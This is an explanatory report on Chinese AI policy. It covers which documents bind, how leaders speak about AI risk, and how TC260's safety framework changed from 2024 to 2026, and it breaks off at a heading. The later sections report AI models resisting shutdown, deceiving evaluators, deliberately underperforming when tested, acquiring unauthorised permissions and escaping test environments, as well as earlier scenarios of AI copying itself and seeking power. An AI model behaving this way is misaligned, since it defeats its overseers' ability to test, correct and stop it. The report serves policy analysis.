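# Chinese government documents on advanced AI risk and value alignment, and how far they bind

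## Who writes Chinese AI policy and which documents bind

China governs artificial intelligence through documents that vary widely in binding force. Some are statutes and ministry rules that companies must obey. Many more are plans, standards and guidance, and the most striking passages about the dangers of AI tend to come from these. Since 2024 official documents have warned that advanced AI could escape human control, help people build weapons or attack networks, and hold the wrong values. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition of a risk catalogue from the national standards committee on cybersecurity, describes models that deceive their testers, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. Its preface adds that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

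A company that ignores a TC260 warning breaks no legal rule, and TC260 has no power to fine anyone. A Chinese developer would still be unwise to ignore the warning, because the regulator that guided TC260's drafting also decides which chatbots companies may release to the public.

### The bodies behind the texts

That regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads on the internet, data and AI services. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* explains that the CAC makes rules, grants licences and punishes offenders like a state agency, and is also an organ under the Communist Party's Central Committee. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment adds, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, that it serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. He writes that for most of the past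 five years the CAC worried mainly about "content security", the political risk in what algorithms and models show people, but that in roughly the last two it has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools.

TC260, under the CAC's guidance, writes most of China's AI safety standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI rules. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and drafts standards. Since mid-2023, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has signed key AI rules directly after the CAC. Sheehan reports that the leadership also gave the NDRC an unannounced role coordinating AI policy, though he cautions that outsiders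 can see little of how this works.

The foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy and coordinates it through its Department of Arms Control. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. Because authority is spread this widely, no Chinese body is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous the most advanced models are, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

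### The ladder, from Party decisions to think-tank reports

Party decisions and leaders' speeches carry the most power but have no legal rank. In its July 2024 decision on reform, for instance, the Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety. Such a text binds Party members and, through them, the agencies they run. An official who disregards it risks Party discipline and a stalled career, but a court would not find a company in breach of it. According to Sheehan, the upper Party and state organs give direction and approval, while the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries write nearly all the AI rules.

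Below the Party, statutes determine how legal documents rank. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws above the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and those regulations above the rules of individual ministries. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) specifies which punishments each kind of document may create.

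Only the National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee can pass laws. Laws bind everyone, and only a law may introduce detention as an administrative penalty. In 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* summarises the article as requiring the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Although the article has the rank of law, it sets no detailed duties for companies.

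China has no comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 the Standing Committee planned only further research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May the State Council put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), but The Legal 500 found no official draft. The legislature has acted on AI diplomacy. In November it ratified the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification commits the Chinese state but does not bind Chinese developers.

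Laws also take longer to make than ministry rules. A bill normally goes through three rounds of deliberation, with at least 30 days for public comment on the draft. A ministry's leadership can adopt a rule at its own meeting, and the ministry's head can then sign it.

The State Council issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. These bind companies and citizens nationwide and can carry any administrative penalty except detention. They have mostly addressed AI in passing. For example, the 2024 regulation on network data security requires providers of generative AI to protect the security of their training data.

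Most binding AI duties sit one level lower, in departmental rules. The best known are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Seven bodies, led by the CAC, signed them because a matter under several ministries' authority needs either a joint rule or a State Council regulation. According to the law firm White & Case, the measures bind anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies, but exclude research that never reaches the public. The firm calls the measures an "administrative regulation", a term that Chinese law reserves for State Council texts, so English readers can easily mistake them for a higher-ranking regulation.

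Ministries have limited power to punish breaches of their rules. If a law or State Council regulation already provides a penalty, a ministry can fill in the details. Otherwise, it can only warn, criticise publicly or levy a fine below a ceiling set by the State Council. It also cannot add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council text. To shut down a developer for training a dangerous model, a ministry would therefore first need a law or State Council regulation that made closure a penalty for such conduct. Partly for this reason, two Chinese legal scholars writing in China Daily (*AI governance calls for effective legislation*, 2026) want the legislature eventually to move the existing requirements on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law.

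"Opinions", notices and similar papers from government agencies come next. Those that affect the public's rights and duties are usually called normative documents. The basic text on them is a 2018 notice from the General Office of the State Council to all ministries and provinces, *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知*. It defines them as having general binding force, so the common description of them as mere advice is too simple. But agencies may not use them to create penalties, licences or coercive measures, or to add unlawfully to anyone's duties. The documents can spell out an existing obligation, and a regulator that wants to punish someone must rely on a higher-ranking text.

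One example in AI is the set of opinions on agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level groundwork. Agencies mostly use opinions like these to tell other officials what to work on. But agencies do not always keep to the limits. The General Office wrote its notice because they were still issuing what it called "bizarre" documents that infringed people's lawful rights, and it threatened to discipline the officials responsible.

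Companies in China must follow mandatory national standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, according to the translation in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), from a European standards project in China. Companies may not sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard, and those that do face civil claims, penalties under product-quality and consumer law, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, while the 2025 standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services is recommended. A recommended standard can still bind a company, because companies must disclose which standards they follow and are liable in civil law if they fall short of one they have publicly declared.

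Technical frameworks such as TC260's are not binding. The CAC's 2025 announcement of the second edition described the framework as a technical document of the committee, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Think-tank reports, such as CAICT's 2023 paper on governing large models, have even less authority. They have no legal effect and do not necessarily represent the views of the ministry that owns the think tank, but their writers often help draft later standards.

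### Why companies heed texts that do not bind them

The filing system is the most direct reason developers follow a standard that is only recommended. Generative AI services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before they launch. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, points out that a model must meet the CAC's standards to pass. In practice, this makes the recommended standard on generative AI, which includes keeping a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refreshing it monthly, a condition of entering the market. A company could in principle decline to follow the standard, but would then have to satisfy the CAC in some other way.

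Advisory texts also tend to lead to binding rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) traces this for the Framework. Four months after the first edition, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and within a year some of those standards, on labelling, were in force. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. That edition's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, so companies can see upcoming rules and have some say in them.

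Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, similarly interprets the CAC as having been in no hurry to write more binding rules after those on generative AI, and as keeping its influence through annual updates of the Framework. The Framework is therefore a fairly easy way for companies to learn what worries the people who will later inspect them.

The second edition covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer stress that outsiders do not know how the Party ranks them. So far, the main purpose of binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Labelling became law quickly because it served that aim as well as others. An entry on deceptive models may not become law as quickly, if at all.

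### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, the absence of attacks or threats to the state. On the cover of Framework 3.0, the same two characters are translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee, TC260. Under risks inherent to AI itself, TC260 lists models that deceive their testers, along with a complaint that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Most Western researchers would call the first a safety problem. The second is a grievance about trade and national power, but the committee's English contents page calls the whole group "inherent safety risks".

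Because *anquan* is ambiguous, analysts disagree about what Chinese AI policy puts first. Colville argues that Western observers who see China converging on their own worries have misread the word, and that it refers first to the regime's political security. He cites the 2025 standard on generative AI, which lists 31 risks. At the top are violations of the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, which generated content must uphold. Sheehan and Singer, working from the second edition of the Framework, find growing attention to weapons and to AI that escapes human control. Both readings fit the texts they rest on, but Colville's is better supported as an account of what companies must do today, because the standard governs entry to the market and the Framework does not. Neither reading settles what *anquan* means in other documents, where the only guide is the particular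 harm that the drafters attach to it.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Loss of control (失控) means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction, but writers differ widely on how serious the failure must be. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that some researchers reserve the term for a permanent and irrecoverable loss of human oversight. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes mere deviation from bounded and strict loss of control. In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses the Chinese term for a single malfunctioning robot in a warehouse fleet and for agents that misbehave, and elsewhere it writes of AI breaking away from human control altogether. A Chinese official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore mean a faulty delivery robot or the end of human authority, and readers have to tell which from the context.

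Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or a threat to human survival. The term describes the size of the damage, whereas loss of control describes how it happens. An agent that deletes a company's database against orders is out of control, but the harm is too small to be catastrophic. Catastrophe is also possible without loss of control, for example if a model follows a terrorist's instructions to help make a pathogen. Sheehan and Singer count both weapons misuse and loss of human control as catastrophic risks in the second edition. In the opening principles of the third edition, TC260 calls for work on shared norms against catastrophic AI risks but does not define those risks there.

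### What each kind of document can prove

A leader's speech is good evidence of what the Party wants officials to take seriously, but not of what companies must do. A framework shows what regulators and their technical advisers consider plausible enough to write down, and which standards may follow. Binding rules are the best evidence of what the state is prepared to enforce, although they do not show how often it enforces them.

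The Framework's official English translation suggests that it is partly meant for foreign readers, but the CAC launched the second edition at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this, and from the standards that followed the first edition, that the Framework mainly addresses Chinese agencies and developers. A declaration written for a summit should be presumed to mainly address foreign readers.

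A danger's absence from the binding rules is harder to interpret, because laws take a long time to pass and a ministry can impose little on its own. The leadership may still be worried about it. But if the danger stays in advisory texts through several editions while other risks move into law, low priority becomes the more likely explanation.

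## What Chinese leaders and Party plans say about AI risk

China's top leaders usually address AI risk in a sentence or a paragraph of a text about growth, computer chips or international cooperation. Between July 2024 and July 2026, their remarks went from a general call for oversight to an explicit warning about loss of control. Specialists disagree about how much the change means.

### The Third Plenum and the "gray rhino"

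The Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety" at its Third Plenum in July 2024, which produced its decision on reform. The wording is quoted in *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. It does not specify which dangers the committee meant or which agency should provide the oversight.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes how officials soon included AI in plans for emergencies and national security. On 25 February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with a version that lists AI among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on building a safer China. At that session, AI came under "public security", together with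 natural disasters, workplace accidents and unsafe food and drugs. In this grouping, *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", concerns accidents at least as much as attacks.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and head of the Party's science and technology commission, called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a common term for a danger that is highly likely but neglected. According to Concordia AI, he was referring to the race between countries, not to AI escaping its makers' control. Ding also compared AI safety to the brakes of a car on a motorway, saying that if they do not work, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". On this argument, safety is worth having because it makes speed possible, so leaders who want fast growth can endorse it without giving anything up.

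Concordia AI saw heightened concern in Ding's choice of words. Top officials rarely call anything a gray rhino, and when they used the term about finance, government action tended to accompany the warning. But Ding was speaking to foreigners, and a warning against disorderly competition also helped China's case against American export controls. Six weeks later, the government left AI safety out of its annual work report to the legislature.

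### Two Politburo sessions

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that he said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He asked for faster work on AI laws and ethical rules, and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua did not report what these systems should watch for or who should run them.

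Most of the session was about development. Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software that were "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's *Forum* on the session explains that control in this phrase means freedom from foreign dependence. A few paragraphs later, Xi used the same Chinese word, *kekong* (可控), for the behaviour of AI itself. Some mentions of "control" in Chinese speeches are therefore about chip supply and are not evidence of worry about rogue AI.

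The specialists DigiChina invited to comment disagreed about the risk passage. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xinhua mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence, and the expert who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it unusual for such a senior document to spend a whole paragraph on safety, but noted that officials had proposed similar mechanisms in 2021 ethics guidelines. They thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

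Toner's inference from the choice of lecturer looks weaker now, because three months later Zheng warned at the World AI Conference that AI could slip out of control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. No public record shows whether he had told the Politburo the same. The sceptics had better evidence on the broader question of priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern while putting innovation and growth first. Xinhua's report fits that judgement, since risk comes up in the fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks.

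Reports of these sessions can leave out a lot, as those on the session of 30 January 2026 show. That session covered "future industries", among them quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and AI in robots. The lecturer this time was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, MIIT's think tank. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted officials to "guard against related risks", as translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), is equally vague.

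Four months later the Party's theory journal, Qiushi (2026), printed the full speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026). In it, Xi repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response and named the "new types of risk" they were for: technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics and abuse of data. Xinhua's editors had reduced these to "related risks". They may have trimmed the April 2025 speech in the same way, so when analysts say that a leader has used a phrase for the first time, they can only mean the first time in public.

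Even when the January passage is read in full, the "technology" that might run out of control means every field on Xi's list, not AI specifically. He raised the risks in the last of his five points, after innovation, companies and finance. In the same point he asked for unified central leadership so that agencies would not issue conflicting policies, and for regulation that left industry lively but well managed. He added that officials who did not understand new technology would be like the blind men feeling an elephant.

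### The Five-Year Plan

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. The Supreme People's Court quoted its wording on AI rules in September, in guidance to judges on AI disputes. The planners promised to improve AI laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, a list that repeats Xi's words of April 2025 almost exactly. They also promised to explore rules on who owns AI-generated works and on how to divide responsibility among developers, operators and users. Chinese courts already face both problems. The passage the court quoted does not cover weapons or machines that escape control.

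### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), the bilingual text of the address, covers risk in three places.

The longest passage is the second of four proposals to the world's governments. Xi said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. They should establish laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Later he said China's own policy gave development and *anquan* equal weight so that AI, which he compared to a fine horse, would run both fast and steadily. Just before his closing words, he said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly measures against loss of control (失控) had to improve.

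Xi did not define inherent (内生) or secondary (衍生) risks. Read literally, inherent risks arise inside the technology and secondary risks follow from its effects. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggests, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, that the distinction could reflect worry about safety flaws in model design. That is possible, but the distinction is thin evidence for it. The "inherent" group in TC260's Framework includes risks as different as deceptive models and foreign export controls, so an official could use the word without thinking of misbehaving AI.

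Xi's phrase in Shanghai, "always under human control", is more definite than "controllable". Arcesati notes that Chinese officials have used "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xi's phrase does not fit the last of these, because a foreign chip is already under human control. But he did not say which humans should have control, and a Party official could read the phrase as a demand for tighter political supervision.

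Xi's first proposal was to seize a "historic opportunity" and encourage open source, which in AI mostly means open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so it is harder to control. Xi did not discuss how encouraging open source fits with his call for human control. In the same paragraph as that call, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security and placing one country's security above that of others. He was objecting to American restrictions on technology, although he did not name the United States.

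The official English translation differs from the Chinese in several places that bear on risk.

| Chinese | Official English | More literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| 发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | gives equal weight to development and *anquan* |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | safe (or secure), reliable and controllable |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" | the more precisely we must judge how far to regulate |
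| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control |

In the first row, the translators dropped the balance with development, so China sounds more devoted to safety in English than in Chinese. In the second, they translated *anquan* as both "safety" and "security" and left out "reliable". The last two rows come from a single Chinese sentence built on the pattern "the more … the more". In it, Xi made the urgency of safety measures depend on the speed of the technology, but the translation loses this link by using "constantly". He also spoke of judging how far to regulate, which implies that there can be too much regulation as well as too little.

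The shorter English account, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the sentence about human control but omits the one about loss of control. If Xi's staff had included the loss-of-control sentence mainly to impress foreigners, the ministry would have had good reason to keep it. But summaries drop many things, and the full English text was public the same day.

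### Disagreement over what the speech meant

Press reports mostly passed over the warning. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) led with open source and the challenge to American dominance. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) led with global cooperation and the objection to overstretching national security. MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, gave the warning more prominence. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) opens its list of recent statements with Xi's sentence on loss of control. MIRI uses an ellipsis to omit Xi's words about developing AI for good and regulating it precisely. The omission doesn't change what he said about control, but it makes the warning look less hedged than it was.

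In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Arcesati writes that, to her knowledge, Xi had never before mentioned loss of control specifically in relation to AI. She also notes that he raised it in a public speech, whereas outsiders usually learn of his fuller remarks on AI from summaries of closed meetings. She takes the phrase to mean AI systems that go wrong in operation. She sees no clear sign, in the speech or in other policy signals, that the leadership worries about alignment as safety researchers understand it, which is getting a powerful system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Xi did speak of shaping AI with "humanity's common values", but under the heading of respect between civilisations.

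Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives more weight to the passage's placement. She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only dutifully, and that Xi's prominent mention of inherent and secondary risks marks a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Xi's earlier remarks support her reading. He left risk until near the end in April 2025 and until his last point in January 2026, but made it the second of four points in Shanghai. The occasion may partly explain the change, since the Shanghai event was also a high-level meeting on the global governance of AI.

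Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models having caught up. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and focus on regulating applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their worries. Lu's explanation could hold even if Xi is not privately alarmed, and she says it remains to be seen whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". She adds that China's requirements for the underlying models are modest for now.

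Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She says Chinese firms might stop publishing their models because training costs and the risks of releasing powerful models are both rising. But she took Xi's support for open source as a sign that China was not ready to give it up. Her firm's newsletter, *Regulating open source* (2026), likewise describes regulation as a rising priority, with stability ahead of near-term gains.

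Schaefer's forecast rests partly on Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response. But Xi had made nearly the same call fifteen months earlier, when Singer too had expected quick regulation. In Shanghai he addressed it to all countries, and in the Chinese text he spoke only of "promoting" the construction of such systems. The repetition shows that the idea has lasted, but it is a poor guide to when rules will arrive. Schaefer also gives a better reason to expect them, which is that the risks of releasing models grow with the models' abilities.

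Arcesati's caution seems right on the narrow question of alignment, because a leader can want emergency measures against runaway systems without any theory of why a system would run away. But Xi's silence about training methods does not show that he thinks the alignment problem is unreal, since heads of government seldom discuss such methods.

### Control as human judgement

Arcesati interprets the speech using an essay that Qiushi, the Party's top theory journal, had just published. She does not name the essay, but her description closely fits *Let Technology Always Remain a Tool of Humans* (让技术永远成为人的工具), dated 15 July and written under Wen Ping, a pen name used for commentary. The essay warns that people will voluntarily give up control by submitting to algorithms.

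Wen Ping argues that because AI predicts well, people stop exercising independent judgement. They start to describe growth in terms of "parameters" and other people as "user profiles". Eventually, in this account, algorithms distribute information, resources and opportunities by rules that ordinary citizens can neither understand nor challenge, and people become "data nodes" in a system they no longer direct. Wen Ping calls this the dissolution of human subjectivity. The essay cites Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should never dominate people, and it attributes the overestimation of algorithms to a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency.

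An algorithm that did exactly what its owner wanted could still bring about the outcome Wen Ping fears. A perfectly aligned system might do so faster because people would trust it more. Many Western safety researchers would classify this as a social effect, not loss of control. The essay does not use the Chinese term for loss of control.

Wen Ping proposes familiar remedies: better laws, ethics review from research to use, accountability for companies and more public education about AI. Wen also writes that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly institutional norms must keep pace. Two days later Xi used the same construction, and the same word for "promptly", about measures against loss of control. The construction is common in official Chinese, so the similarity does not prove that the same people drafted both texts. But it makes it more plausible that, as Arcesati suggests,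 the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of control in which human judgement and authority matter as much as containing machines. A signed commentary carries far less weight than a speech by Xi, however, and the Party could easily hold this broad idea while also having a narrower fear of rogue systems.

The essay also records that on 8 July Xi told the country's leading scientists that AI and other frontier technologies were increasingly showing a "double-edged sword" effect. Lu also noticed that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at that meeting. Xi raised the dangers of AI with both Chinese scientists and foreign guests that month.

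### The security minister's foreign models

Two months after the Shanghai speech, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin warned of a different danger. He wrote in an article of 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. Reuters reported on the article in a story that The Straits Times published as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

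Despite that headline, Chen's warning, as reported, is about attack. The models he named would do harm by working well for someone hostile to China, so *anquan* here plainly means security. His earlier Qiushi essay of April 2025, which Concordia AI summarises, had a similar slant. He accused advanced nations of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the balance of power. Concordia AI read his use of the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" as concern about loss of control. That reading is generous, since the same three words were already used at the 2018 Politburo session.

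Chen runs an intelligence service, so he naturally looks for enemies first. His article is good evidence that the security apparatus takes AI-enabled cyberattacks seriously, but counting it as a warning about runaway AI would confuse two fears that call for different policies. A government that fears foreign hackers has reason to build stronger models of its own as quickly as it can, whereas fear of losing control of those models is a reason to slow down.

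### How officials use a leader's words

The Politburo's study sessions give a rough measure of its priorities. By early 2026 the current Politburo had devoted about a quarter of them to technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). This covers technology in general, and most of the attention went to growth and self-reliance. The passages on risk show ministries that the leadership approves of work on AI safety. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, describes the officials' careful language there as guidance that companies will interpret and may profit from following.

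The court guidance of September 2026 is a clear example of officials acting on that permission. When presenting it, the Supreme People's Court cited Xi's April 2025 remarks on monitoring and emergency response, quoted in full his Shanghai sentence on loss of control, and repeated the image of the horse that runs both fast and steadily. The guidance's 24 articles cover face-swapping and voice-cloning, invasions of privacy, self-driving cars, copyright and the liability of chatbot providers. Judges are to consider how autonomous a system is and what its developer did to prevent harm, but the guidance contains no special rules for AI that escapes human control.

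Xi's sentence was the political reason for this document, but the court took the law in it from existing statutes such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law. A person whose face appears in an unauthorised video can sue under the Civil Code, but nobody could sue a developer for failing to improve its measures against loss of control "promptly".

In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he gave no funding figure, deadline or responsible agency for the monitoring and emergency systems he wanted. In March 2025 the NDRC announced a new venture fund for technologies including AI. Concordia AI thought the fund could include some investment in safety, but expected most of the money to go to development.

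## What the national AI safety framework says could go wrong

TC260 has published a new edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Chinese technical experts had been writing in it about machines that might escape human control for almost two years when Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI must be "always under human control". Each edition lists dangers and pairs them with remedies. Many of the dangers reappear each year in different words, so the changes give some idea of which worries have grown.

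### Three groups of risk

In the 2026 edition, TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, including its training data and the chips and software it runs on. Application risks arise in use, whether from carelessness, abuse or attack. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The official English text calls this last group "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, but both translate the same Chinese word (衍生).

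TC260 added the secondary group in 2025 to cover the effects of large-scale adoption, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), has only two groups, inherent and application risks, although Geopolitechs describes it as having three. That edition lists the danger of AI seizing control from humans under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and childbirth.

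TC260 gives technical remedies for each group of risks, so how it sorts a danger affects what developers read about it. The grouping is a poor guide for anyone interested in loss of control, because it separates risks that could easily be three stages of one accident. In the third edition, a model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a network without instructions is an application risk, and AI that breaks away from human control altogether is a secondary risk.

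### Five dangers in three editions

| Danger | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same scenario, now after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle on preventing loss of control | Models may deceive testers, hide abilities and refuse instructions; misbehaving agents are a "prominent" risk |
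| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI reduces the skill that non-experts need | Models hold weapons knowledge that terrorists could extract | A call to study shared norms on "catastrophic risks" in general |
| Cyberattack | People use AI to attack more cheaply and efficiently | Not among the main changes that Sheehan and Singer identify | Agents may start attacks themselves while doing a legitimate task |
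| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| AI that speeds up its own improvement | No entry | Sudden leaps in intelligence, with no cause given | A "self-accelerating" trend has already appeared |

Western writers usually group the weapons in the second row as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The first two editions of TC260's framework list missiles instead of radiological weapons.

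### From a future takeover to misbehaving models

The first edition, from 2024, has one sentence on AI becoming uncontrollable. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, wrote that as the technology develops, AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. A table at the end of the document matches each risk with countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI, it refers to a single line, in which TC260 asks for emergency management measures in AI systems used by government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. That measure would not cover an AI that copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

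In the second edition, the scenario contains almost the same list of behaviours, as the passage quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) shows. TC260 added a trigger, saying it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond expectations. The committee did not explain what might cause a leap. If abilities grow gradually, regulators can tighten the rules as warning signs appear, but a sudden jump could leave them with safeguards built for a weaker system.

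The larger change in 2025 was a new governance principle on trusted application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in the official commentary that it was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the Framework's main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. That seems too strong, since the document still dealt mostly with ordinary risks, but the principle did make preventing loss of control one of the committee's general aims. In 2024, loss of control had been the last item in a list of ethical problems.

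TC260 kept the principle in the third edition but shifted its emphasis to the danger of agents whose behaviour gets out of control. It then asks for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, which closely matches the list in Xi's Shanghai speech. The committee had written about human control before Xi did, so it is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. The first principle now calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", as well as to the public's rights, the public interest and national security. The equivalent sentence in 2024 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

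The entry that differs most from earlier editions covers behaviour that developers do not expect. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. In the old scenario, AI acquired resources as the first step towards a struggle with humanity for control, whereas here a model might do so to finish a task. The model needs no self-awareness or desire for power, and the developer may notice only that the task was done unusually well.

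In a box headed "risks of unexpected autonomous behaviour", TC260 describes cases from industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and interfered with the shutdown mechanism to continue their task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Other models broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no model or developer, and says the behaviour came from "individual" models.

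Drawing on these cases, the committee writes that growing autonomy could make safety constraints fail and help models avoid human intervention, and that this raises new problems for controlling systems, interrupting them and testing them reliably. The evidence is second-hand, since the box cites industry reports and gives no results from Chinese state tests. Even so, the committee was now describing things that had happened, whereas in 2024 and 2025 it had written about loss of control in the future tense.

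In another entry, TC260 gives a reason why models might behave this way. It writes that a model cannot effectively internalise safety rules if developers do too little "safety alignment" in training. This is relevant to the debate over Xi's speech, after which Rebecca Arcesati saw no clear sign that China's leaders worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. The entry is short and TC260 is not the leadership, but the committee works under the CAC's guidance, and two months after the speech it was treating a failure of training as a source of danger.

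### AI that improves itself

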